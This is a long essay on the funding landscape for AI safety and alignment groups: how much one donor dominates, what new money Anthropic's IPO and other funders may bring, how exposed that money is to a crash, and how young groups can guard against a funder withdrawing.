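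Oliver Habryka claimed that Good Ventures provided at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Luke Muehlhauser denied it. On a simple count Muehlhauser was right, since Good Ventures' share was about 85 per cent in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025.

Habryka, however, wanted to leave out money that other donors would have given anyway. Let *d* be the other donors' share of the total, and *c* the fraction of their money that moved only because of the adviser:

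Good Ventures' adjusted share = (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d + c × d)

For one large pooled project, Habryka gave the adviser about half the credit. If *c* is 0.5 throughout, Good Ventures' adjusted share was 92 per cent in 2024 and 89 per cent in 2025. The share would reach 95 per cent only if *c* were as low as 0.30 in 2024 and 0.21 in 2025.

Habryka's figure was probably somewhat too high, though not absurd. He had offered to bet only that the adjusted share for 2024 was above 90 per cent, and on his own assumption he would have narrowly won. He accepted that the share could be much lower for AI governance, Muehlhauser's area, which Habryka knew less about. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can check *c*, and the $200 million covers every cause, so the share for AI safety could be quite different.

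Some of the money that looks new also comes from an existing donor. Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF's main round is about 45 per cent of what SFF expects to give in 2026. A group that adds an SFF grant to one from Coefficient Giving is assessed by a second set of judges, but most of its money may still come from Moskovitz.

### Who decides?

Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 other donors, and they decline most of its recommendations, so they do use their own judgement. But they can choose only among the grants its staff propose, unless they also look for grants elsewhere.

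This greatly limits how much extra donors can help a founder whom the staff have misjudged. In the earlier example, a founder with a 30 per cent chance at each of four independent funders had a 76 per cent chance of at least one grant. If all four relied on one adviser who approved such proposals 30 per cent of the time, the founder's chance could not exceed 30 per cent, and adding more donors who relied on the same adviser would not raise that limit.

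The new AI wealth could end up in the same position. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in an area that Good Ventures left in 2024. He said in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with the advisers who plan donors' giving might matter more. Alexander Berger said in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Its role could still be very large, and it already has the staff and a long list of grantees to show new donors.

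Longview Philanthropy is the biggest alternative among the advisers. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, mostly by recommending grants to its own wealthy clients. Its staff also allocate the money in two funds, one for frontier AI and one for digital minds. A founder whom Coefficient Giving has turned down can get a new evaluation there, though outsiders can't tell how many of Longview's clients also take advice from Coefficient Giving.

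The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is much smaller. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. It has several donors but apparently only one full-time employee, so it gives the field only one more person deciding what to fund.

Tallinn's own priorities differ more from Coefficient Giving's. He wants to restrict AI development, for example through speed limits, off-switches and certification for data centres. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets across many possible futures. A group that campaigns for strict limits therefore has a better reason to approach Tallinn than getting a second opinion, because he shares its aim.

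SFF's part-time recommenders check applications less thoroughly than their number suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had served as a recommender three times and had worked well beyond the required hours in the last two rounds. He still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. If he and the adviser's staff use similar rules, such as trusting people they both know, they may well reject the same founders.

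Schmidt Sciences looks further from this circle, because it mainly funds academics. Its AI safety programme listed 27 grants totalling $10 million in 2025. Another of the Schmidts' programmes, AI2050, supports fellows doing socially useful AI research that is typically hard to fund, according to Observer. This money is more useful to a university researcher than to a founder who wants to hire six people outside a university. Much of the Schmidts' wider AI funding goes to making AI more capable or more useful, and a smaller part goes to safety.

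The Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that makes the funding decisions. The public share of the money doesn't depend on a philanthropist's continued support, though a new government could cut it. Companies and philanthropies also contribute, so the fund is not completely separate from the other sources.

Some newer funders have pooled their decisions too. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a funding call that Astralis Foundation runs with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. The funders promise a final decision within eight weeks. Few technical alignment groups would qualify, and policy groups that might have approached the two funders separately get a single joint decision. Small-grant schemes such as Manifund and BlueDot add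 many more people deciding on grants, but together they expect to give less than 2 per cent of the field's money in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new decision-maker on the list, and it is hard to separate from the company. It appoints OpenAI's board, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that handles its AI safety grants. Paul Christiano, a member of the foundation's board, co-invented a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and was a senior AI official in the US government, according to 80,000 Hours (2026). His knowledge of alignment may help good technical proposals get funded. But a group that tests OpenAI's models would have the same reason to refuse this money as METR has to refuse gifts from AI companies' staff.

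### How much of the Anthropic money has arrived?

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). OpenAI had not gone public. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to do so.

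Anthropic, its staff and its seven co-founders have made charitable promises. The values below are based on the price on 23 November and published estimates of the shares involved.

| Promised money | Value at $87.64 a share | When it could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff | $21 billion | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Company match for those pledges | $49 billion | Depends on the staff's gifts |
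| Founders' pledges of 80 per cent of their equity | $118 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Despite its size, the Public Benefit Fund will probably do least for young alignment groups. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will keep much of its AI safety research inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible. The only use Anthropic has mentioned is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a group that took its money would in effect be taking Anthropic's money.

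The fund's value will swing more than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund's 5 per cent each time the share price rises by half above a baseline, reportedly the $83 issue price. If the shares reached $124.50 and the board added the 2 per cent, the fund would be worth 2.1 times its value at the issue price (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5).

Money from Anthropic's staff is more promising, because thousands of people will each decide where to give. The company has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in its donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, Anthropic adds three if the employee joined early enough and one if they joined later. The pledges and match come to about $70 billion, or an average of $26 million per participant, although a few early employees surely hold much of it. One of those early employees could easily fund a six-person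 group alone.

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not yet settled the amounts, dates and recipients.

Very little has reached charities so far. Canelakes reports that Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits, and that the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates for AI safeguards, but this is policy spending. It has promised another $350 million for labour-market research and a fellowship that places people at nonprofits. None of these gifts or pledges is a grant to an alignment group.

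Anthropic staff may have given some money privately. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading. The rest is subject to a lock-up, which bars most existing shareholders from selling until about 17 May 2027 but could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. If a donor then asked for an ordinary investigation of two to four months, the money would reach a new group between mid-July and mid-September. Putting the shares into a donor-advised fund could delay this much longer, because such funds have no deadline for paying the money out.

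Alignment groups will also have plenty of competition for these donors' money. Anti-poverty and animal charities are preparing to seek it too, and the Treasury secretary says at least one co-founder will donate to a US government savings programme for children.

Even a small share of the money would matter, though. Berger has projected that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. One per cent of that would be $400 million, almost exactly what Coefficient Giving's two relevant funds listed for 2025. Stan notes that Berger presented this as a modelled projection and that it depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, but only one of them has done so.

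### What would a fall in AI valuations do?

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) as a list of questions for a strategy summit in October, and later published it with comments from about five people. Its first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

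That is about 5 per cent a year, the same as the common shock assumed in the earlier four-funder example. The figure is only a chatbot's guess, but smaller falls are common. Ya Libnan cites a study by the financial company Truist of 32 of the largest share listings ever, in which shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in the first year. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their issue price, its fund, staff pledges and match would be worth about $68 billion.

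Anthropic's revenue was 47 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power. That is nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments, although only about $70 billion falls due within a year.

Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were "pretty leveraged into AI", by which he presumably meant heavily invested in it. Both invested early in Anthropic, but it is much less clear how much they would lose.

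Moskovitz and Tuna's direct exposure looks modest. A year ago their charity's stake in Anthropic equalled only about 2 per cent of what Moskovitz and Good Ventures held. Even if that stake has grown tenfold while the rest stayed level, it would be about a fifth of the total, and an 80 per cent fall in its value would cost them about 16 per cent of what they hold. They could keep funding the field after such a loss. But Moskovitz made his first fortune at Facebook, whose parent company also builds AI models, and outsiders don't know how much of his money is still there.

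Tallinn has published no comparable figure. The Schmidts' money may not be fully independent of the AI industry either. Eric Schmidt invests in AI and used to run Google, which held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the issue price.

The field's exposure to AI companies therefore depends on which funders are counted. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for 13.5 per cent of the $1.85 billion that the listed funders expect to give in 2026. Adding Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons, which all rely heavily on early investors in Anthropic, raises the share to 73 per cent. The lower figure leaves out real connections to AI companies, but the higher one counts all of a donor's giving as exposed even if only a small part of their fortune is in AI.

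Grants also needn't fall as far as a donor's wealth. Olson valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, while Dwarkesh, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, put it at $180 billion after a later funding round. An 80 per cent fall would leave between $26 billion and $36 billion. The foundation planned to give about $1 billion across all causes in 2026, so it could continue at that pace if it found buyers for its shares, which have no public market. Anthropic's staff would still have roughly $14 billion in pledges and match. Groups that had hired in expectation of growth would be most at risk, because a donor may well respond to such a loss by honouring existing grants and refusing new ones.

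One of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be fine, "because funding is worth much less in that world". The argument is sound if valuations fall because AI progress stalls. Another commenter thought a crash would probably mean that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, was much further off. The field would then have more time and less need to spend quickly.

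But even with more time, groups would still need money for salaries. Testing next year's models would be less urgent, so pausing a group that does this might do little harm. A group doing slow theoretical research would be more likely to finish in time to be useful, so funding it would be worth more. If that group had to close, its researchers might not come back when funding returned.

Another commenter had heard Anthropic employees say that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but did not know whether this was true. If it is, donors with no AI shares would also be poorer, and the UK government would have less to spend. On 23 November, the Nasdaq rose by about 6 per cent while Anthropic fell by 1.4 per cent, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would move in a crash.

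The reply also doesn't cover every kind of crash. AI companies could lose most of their value while the technology keeps improving, because competition drives down prices or because they can't pay for the computing power they have ordered. Chen gave the example of the US government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Anthropic's staff would then have far less to give, but alignment research would be as urgent as before.

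## What else can limit the damage of a withdrawal?

A young group with only one funder can still prepare to lose it. Extra time seems to help most, whether it comes from a long grant that the funder honours after deciding to leave or from an exit grant of about a year. Both are expensive for the funder, and neither brings in a new donor. Telling founders and other donors what Good Ventures won't fund would cost far less, but Good Ventures has been reluctant to do it.

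### Notice and exit grants

Exit grants, which temporarily keep a group going after its funder has decided to leave, were in use long before the 2024 exits. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over two years for Future of Research, a nonprofit that works to improve how scientists do research. Open Philanthropy later gave science policy less attention than it had planned and felt unable to evaluate the group properly. It therefore recommended a final $150,000, enough for one more year at the same rate.

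AI safety groups have received exit grants too. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* lists $1,866,559 for about a year of operations. That month, the FTX estate asked to subpoena the centre, so the centre was losing one large funder while unsure how much of its FTX money it could keep. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant* lists $423,500 for AI safety policy work at a right-leaning think tank in July 2024, a month after the announced exits. The listing gives no reason for the exit, but the timing suggests that the limits on right-of-centre AI policy may have cost at least one group its funding.

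For the six-person group in the earlier example, a one-year exit grant would cost the departing funder $1.5 million. If the director reserves three months for staff notice, nine months remain to find another funder. If each funding decision takes three and a half months, the director has time to apply to two funders one after the other, or to several at once.

A group that loses its funder may have to look for new money at the same time as others. Ten groups of six people would together need $15 million a year, or 43 per cent of what SFF gave the field in 2025. A participant in the forum discussion of the 2024 exits compared them to mass layoffs. People in the US expect more notice of mass layoffs than of a single dismissal, because many people then need similar jobs at once. The participant didn't think past grants obliged a funder to continue, but thought the funder owed patience to groups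 whose position it had helped to create.

Wild Animal Initiative had more time than most to adjust, about two years after the announcement. Its grant of $6 million, about half of its budget, ran for three years to June 2026, and Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay the rest. In its plans for 2025, well before the money ran out, the group cut its grants to outside researchers from $2 million to $670,000, a saving equal to two-thirds of the yearly income it was going to lose. Most alignment groups spend their money on their own staff and probably have nothing so easy to cut.

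The Navigation Fund then planned to fill the gap in wild animal welfare at least until the end of 2026, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. This added about a year and a half to the runway of a New York University programme that had received a $200,000 exit grant (Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*). For Wild Animal Initiative, the promise covered only the six months after Good Ventures' last payment. The group had already warned that even if a new large donor replaced the money, its funding would be less secure, because nobody else had a record of funding the subject at that level and a new donor might soon stop.

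A longer and better-funded exit from another field had mixed results. The MacArthur Foundation, the largest foundation left in nuclear security, gave the field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year, and then about $10 million a year for three final years. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) looked at ten core organisations that shared $12.8 million of flexible support. Nearly half found some replacement money during those final years, but most still worried about sustaining their work. Toma (2022) had expected a gap of about $5 million a year, even after counting new funders such as Longview. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that of the fields MacArthur was leaving, nuclear security was hit hardest because it had so few other funders. An alignment group that lost Good Ventures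 would face much the same shortage of funders.

MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan its exit from the start and be clear about it. The foundation also had a rule for how much help a grantee needed when funding ended. Julia Stasch, then its president, wrote in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that it could simply stop where this wouldn't cause "catastrophic disruption", which she associated with early-stage work and grants for specific proposals. A young alignment group on its first project grant fits both categories, but losing the grant could force it to close. The share of a group's funding that comes from its main funder would be a better guide to how long an exit grant should last.

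A funder can sometimes hand a whole programme to another organisation. Open Philanthropy closed its funding for university groups and passed most of the AI safety ones to Kairos, an organisation that helps people enter the field. The student groups kept a source of money, and a specialist organisation now judges their work. If Kairos relies on Good Ventures, though, the groups still depend on the same donor.

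### Published exclusions

A dominant funder could publish a list of what it won't fund. A founder working on an excluded subject could then go straight to other donors, without spending 20 hours and several months on an application that was bound to fail. Donors would know where their money mattered most. One forum participant thought that someone who learned that Good Ventures wouldn't fund a subject might choose to earn money to donate to it instead of working on it.

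One reader of the 2024 announcement pointed out that potential donors could not know that work on wild animals and invertebrates needed their money. Another wanted Good Ventures to also explain the hazards of each area to new donors.

The burden on Good Ventures would be time and arguments more than money, which is why Moskovitz declined to give details in 2024. There was some progress in October 2025. The update that month named a few subjects and said that clearer limits would hopefully follow, and Coefficient Giving told donors that some conservative groups with useful AI policy work might not suit Good Ventures.

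Good Ventures may be unable to list its limits precisely, since some are fuzzy and it now considers some areas case by case. But it could publish the clear cases without its reasons, which would leave less to argue about. For unclear cases, the adviser could answer a short enquiry before asking for a full proposal, as it offered to do in its 2025 technical call.

### Target ratios and matching

A group that caps its main funder's share of its income creates the implicit match described earlier. The size of the match depends on the cap. If *c* is the highest share the group will accept, each outside dollar allows it to take this much more:

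main funder's extra dollars = c ÷ (1 − c)

If the main funder caps its share of a group's budget at 50 per cent, it can give one dollar for every dollar the group raises elsewhere. With a 40 per cent cap it can give 67 cents, and with a 25 per cent cap only 33 cents. A lower cap leaves the group less exposed to its main funder, but makes it harder for the group to grow.

Under a 50 per cent cap, a group that loses a donor also loses the matching money from Good Ventures. If a new donor and Good Ventures each pay $125,000 a year for a seventh employee, the group loses the whole $250,000 when the donor leaves.

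A strict cap therefore increases the average loss. Assume again that each donor has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. Without a cap, the group keeps 90 per cent of its income on average. With a strict 50 per cent cap, it keeps:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 85.5%

In years when Good Ventures stays, the outside donors give on average 90 per cent of what they gave before, and Good Ventures' half has to shrink with theirs. In years when it leaves, the group has only the outside money, which averages 45 per cent of its old income. The group avoids losing everything at once, but its average loss rises from 10 to 14.5 per cent. It could avoid most of the extra loss by applying the cap only to new grants, or to an average over several years.

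In a formal match, the main funder promises to match what other donors give. Coefficient Giving invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about its occasional one-to-one matches. That threshold excludes almost all ordinary donors. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for a match campaign for a wider group at Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who promise to donate. In each case the main funder spends money it could have used elsewhere. A group that recruits donors mainly through a match may also lose some of them when the main funder leaves and the match ends.

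### Fundraising budgets

Another participant in the 2024 discussion said that most grants in the field roughly cover the cost of the work. A group that gets $200,000 for work that costs $200,000 has nothing left to pay someone to look for donors. Fast-growing companies, by contrast, often put 20 to 60 per cent of their spending into sales and marketing. The participant suggested that Open Philanthropy should put perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of its money towards growth, either by looking for donors itself or by giving grantees more for overheads.

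On a $1 million grant, this would be $200,000 to $400,000. The adviser's usual limits allow much less. If indirect costs can't exceed 15 per cent of direct costs, a $1 million project grant can include about $130,000 for indirect costs, which also has to cover rent and accounting.

If the fundraising money comes out of the same $1 million, the amount left for the work depends on what each fundraising dollar brings in. Let *F* be the fundraising budget and *R* the dollars raised per dollar spent:

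money for the work = $1,000,000 − F + (R × F)

The group breaks even when *R* is 1. To replace the whole grant, it would need an *R* of 5 with a budget of $200,000, or 2.5 with $400,000. A new fundraiser with no contacts might well bring in less than a dollar for each dollar spent in the first year. The group would then do less research and still depend on its main funder.

For the field as a whole, the proposed range looks too high. Forty per cent of the $409 million that Coefficient Giving's two funds listed for 2025 is $164 million, slightly more than all the other listed funders gave that year. Groups would also compete for the same few rich donors, so some of what one group raised would come at another's expense. Money from donors outside the field would be more valuable, but they may have other priorities and try to change the group's.

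Looking for donors centrally may be much cheaper. If Coefficient Giving's team for this cost $2.5 million in 2025, the roughly $100 million extra that other donors gave through it that year comes to $40 for each dollar spent, or $20 if half the money would have come anyway. But this would do little for a group that Coefficient Giving has turned down. A fundraiser shared by several young groups might be a reasonable compromise.

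### Endowments

An endowment would prevent the funder from withdrawing. One forum participant proposed that Good Ventures make a single large payment to a legally independent organisation, which could either give the money away quickly and dissolve, or pay it out over many years. Good Ventures could then tell critics that it no longer controlled the decisions.

Moskovitz had already dropped his own version of this idea because critics would still hold him responsible, but he said he might return to it in some years if it proved impossible to attract a real plurality of donors. Oliver Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect Moskovitz's reputation, and he disliked adding layers between a donor and a grant to hide the connection. Habryka had still argued for an endowment because it would create a genuinely independent funder, though by 2024 he thought it was too late. Moskovitz's reply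 is a good answer to the claim that an endowment would protect him, but it doesn't show that an endowment would fail to protect grantees.

A permanent endowment would also need a lot of capital. If it paid out 5 per cent a year, supporting the six-person group would take $30 million, and matching SFF's 2025 giving would take $700 million. Replacing all of Coefficient Giving's $409 million would take $8.2 billion, most of what Good Ventures held in late 2025. A fund that spent everything within ten years could match SFF's giving with about $350 million, even without investment returns. It would also suit donors who think the next decade matters most for AI. Good Ventures doesn't appear to have tried either kind of fund.

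Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board or dilute his vote on it, but he argued that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from his seat. If he is right, his leaving the board would do little for a group whose grant he didn't want to fund.

### Reserves and longer grants

The six-person group would need $750,000 for a six-month reserve. If it raised 10 per cent more than it spent each year, saving that much would take five years, the whole period in which it counts as young. It could save only from unrestricted money, so its funders would have to agree to give more than the work cost.

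Longer grants limit the damage sooner. If a funder is equally likely to decide to leave at any point in a grant's term, and still pays what it promised, the group has on average half the term left when the funder decides. That is 6 months for a one-year grant, 12 for a two-year grant and 18 for a three-year grant. The funder risks having to keep paying a group that disappoints.

| Measure for the six-person group | What it takes | Extra runway |
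|---|---|---|
| One-year exit grant | $1.5 million from the departing funder | 12 months |
| Three-year grant instead of a two-year one | $1.5 million promised earlier | 6 months on average |
| Full reserve | $750,000 of unrestricted money | 6 months |
| One year of saving 10 per cent | $150,000 of unrestricted money | 1.2 months |
| $300,000-a-year contract, with $1.5 million in the bank | Perhaps one person's time | 3 months |

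Groups may also be tempted to spend their reserves. Wild Animal Initiative's income from donors other than Open Philanthropy fell from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023. It thought it could fix the causes of the decline, so it used its reserves to add a few staff in 2024 instead of cutting back. When it then learned that it was losing its largest donor, it had less money left to adjust with, though it still considered the hiring the right decision given what it had known. Other donors may give less to a group with savings, as perhaps happened to Redwood.

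Employees can hold some of the reserve themselves. A contributor to another forum discussion noted that high salaries make organisations more vulnerable, but let their staff save for when the grants stop. Those savings help a researcher get through a few months without pay, though they don't cover a group's rent or computing bills.

### Earned income

Income from customers extends runway by reducing how much cash a group uses each month:

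runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly earned income)

With $1.5 million in the bank, the six-person group can last 12 months. A contract worth $25,000 a month would extend that to 15 months. But if the contract takes up one person's time, the group could last 14.4 months without it by dismissing that person, so the contract does more to keep the team together than to extend its runway.

Funders have sometimes paid for this kind of change. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for Global Animal Partnership, which runs a rating scheme for farm animal welfare, partly to develop its business model and sources of revenue. In AI, Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, which builds tools to prove that AI-written code is correct. Theorem began as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator. Companies have much less reason to pay for slow theoretical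 alignment research than for correct code.

A forum contributor wrote that selling services gives a group evidence that somebody wants its work, which a grant doesn't. But the contributor warned that future people and animals can't buy anything, so a group that follows its customers may drift away from the people or animals it wanted to help.

The most likely customers for many alignment groups are AI companies. Suppose the six-person group replaces its only funder with $900,000 a year in contracts from one such company and $600,000 in grants from other sources. Its main-funder share falls from 100 to 60 per cent, but its largest source of income is now a company whose models it may need to criticise. The company could end the contracts if it disliked the group's results, and outsiders would have reason to doubt any results that favoured the company. A fall in AI valuations could also end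 the contracts at the same time as donors with AI shares cut their grants.
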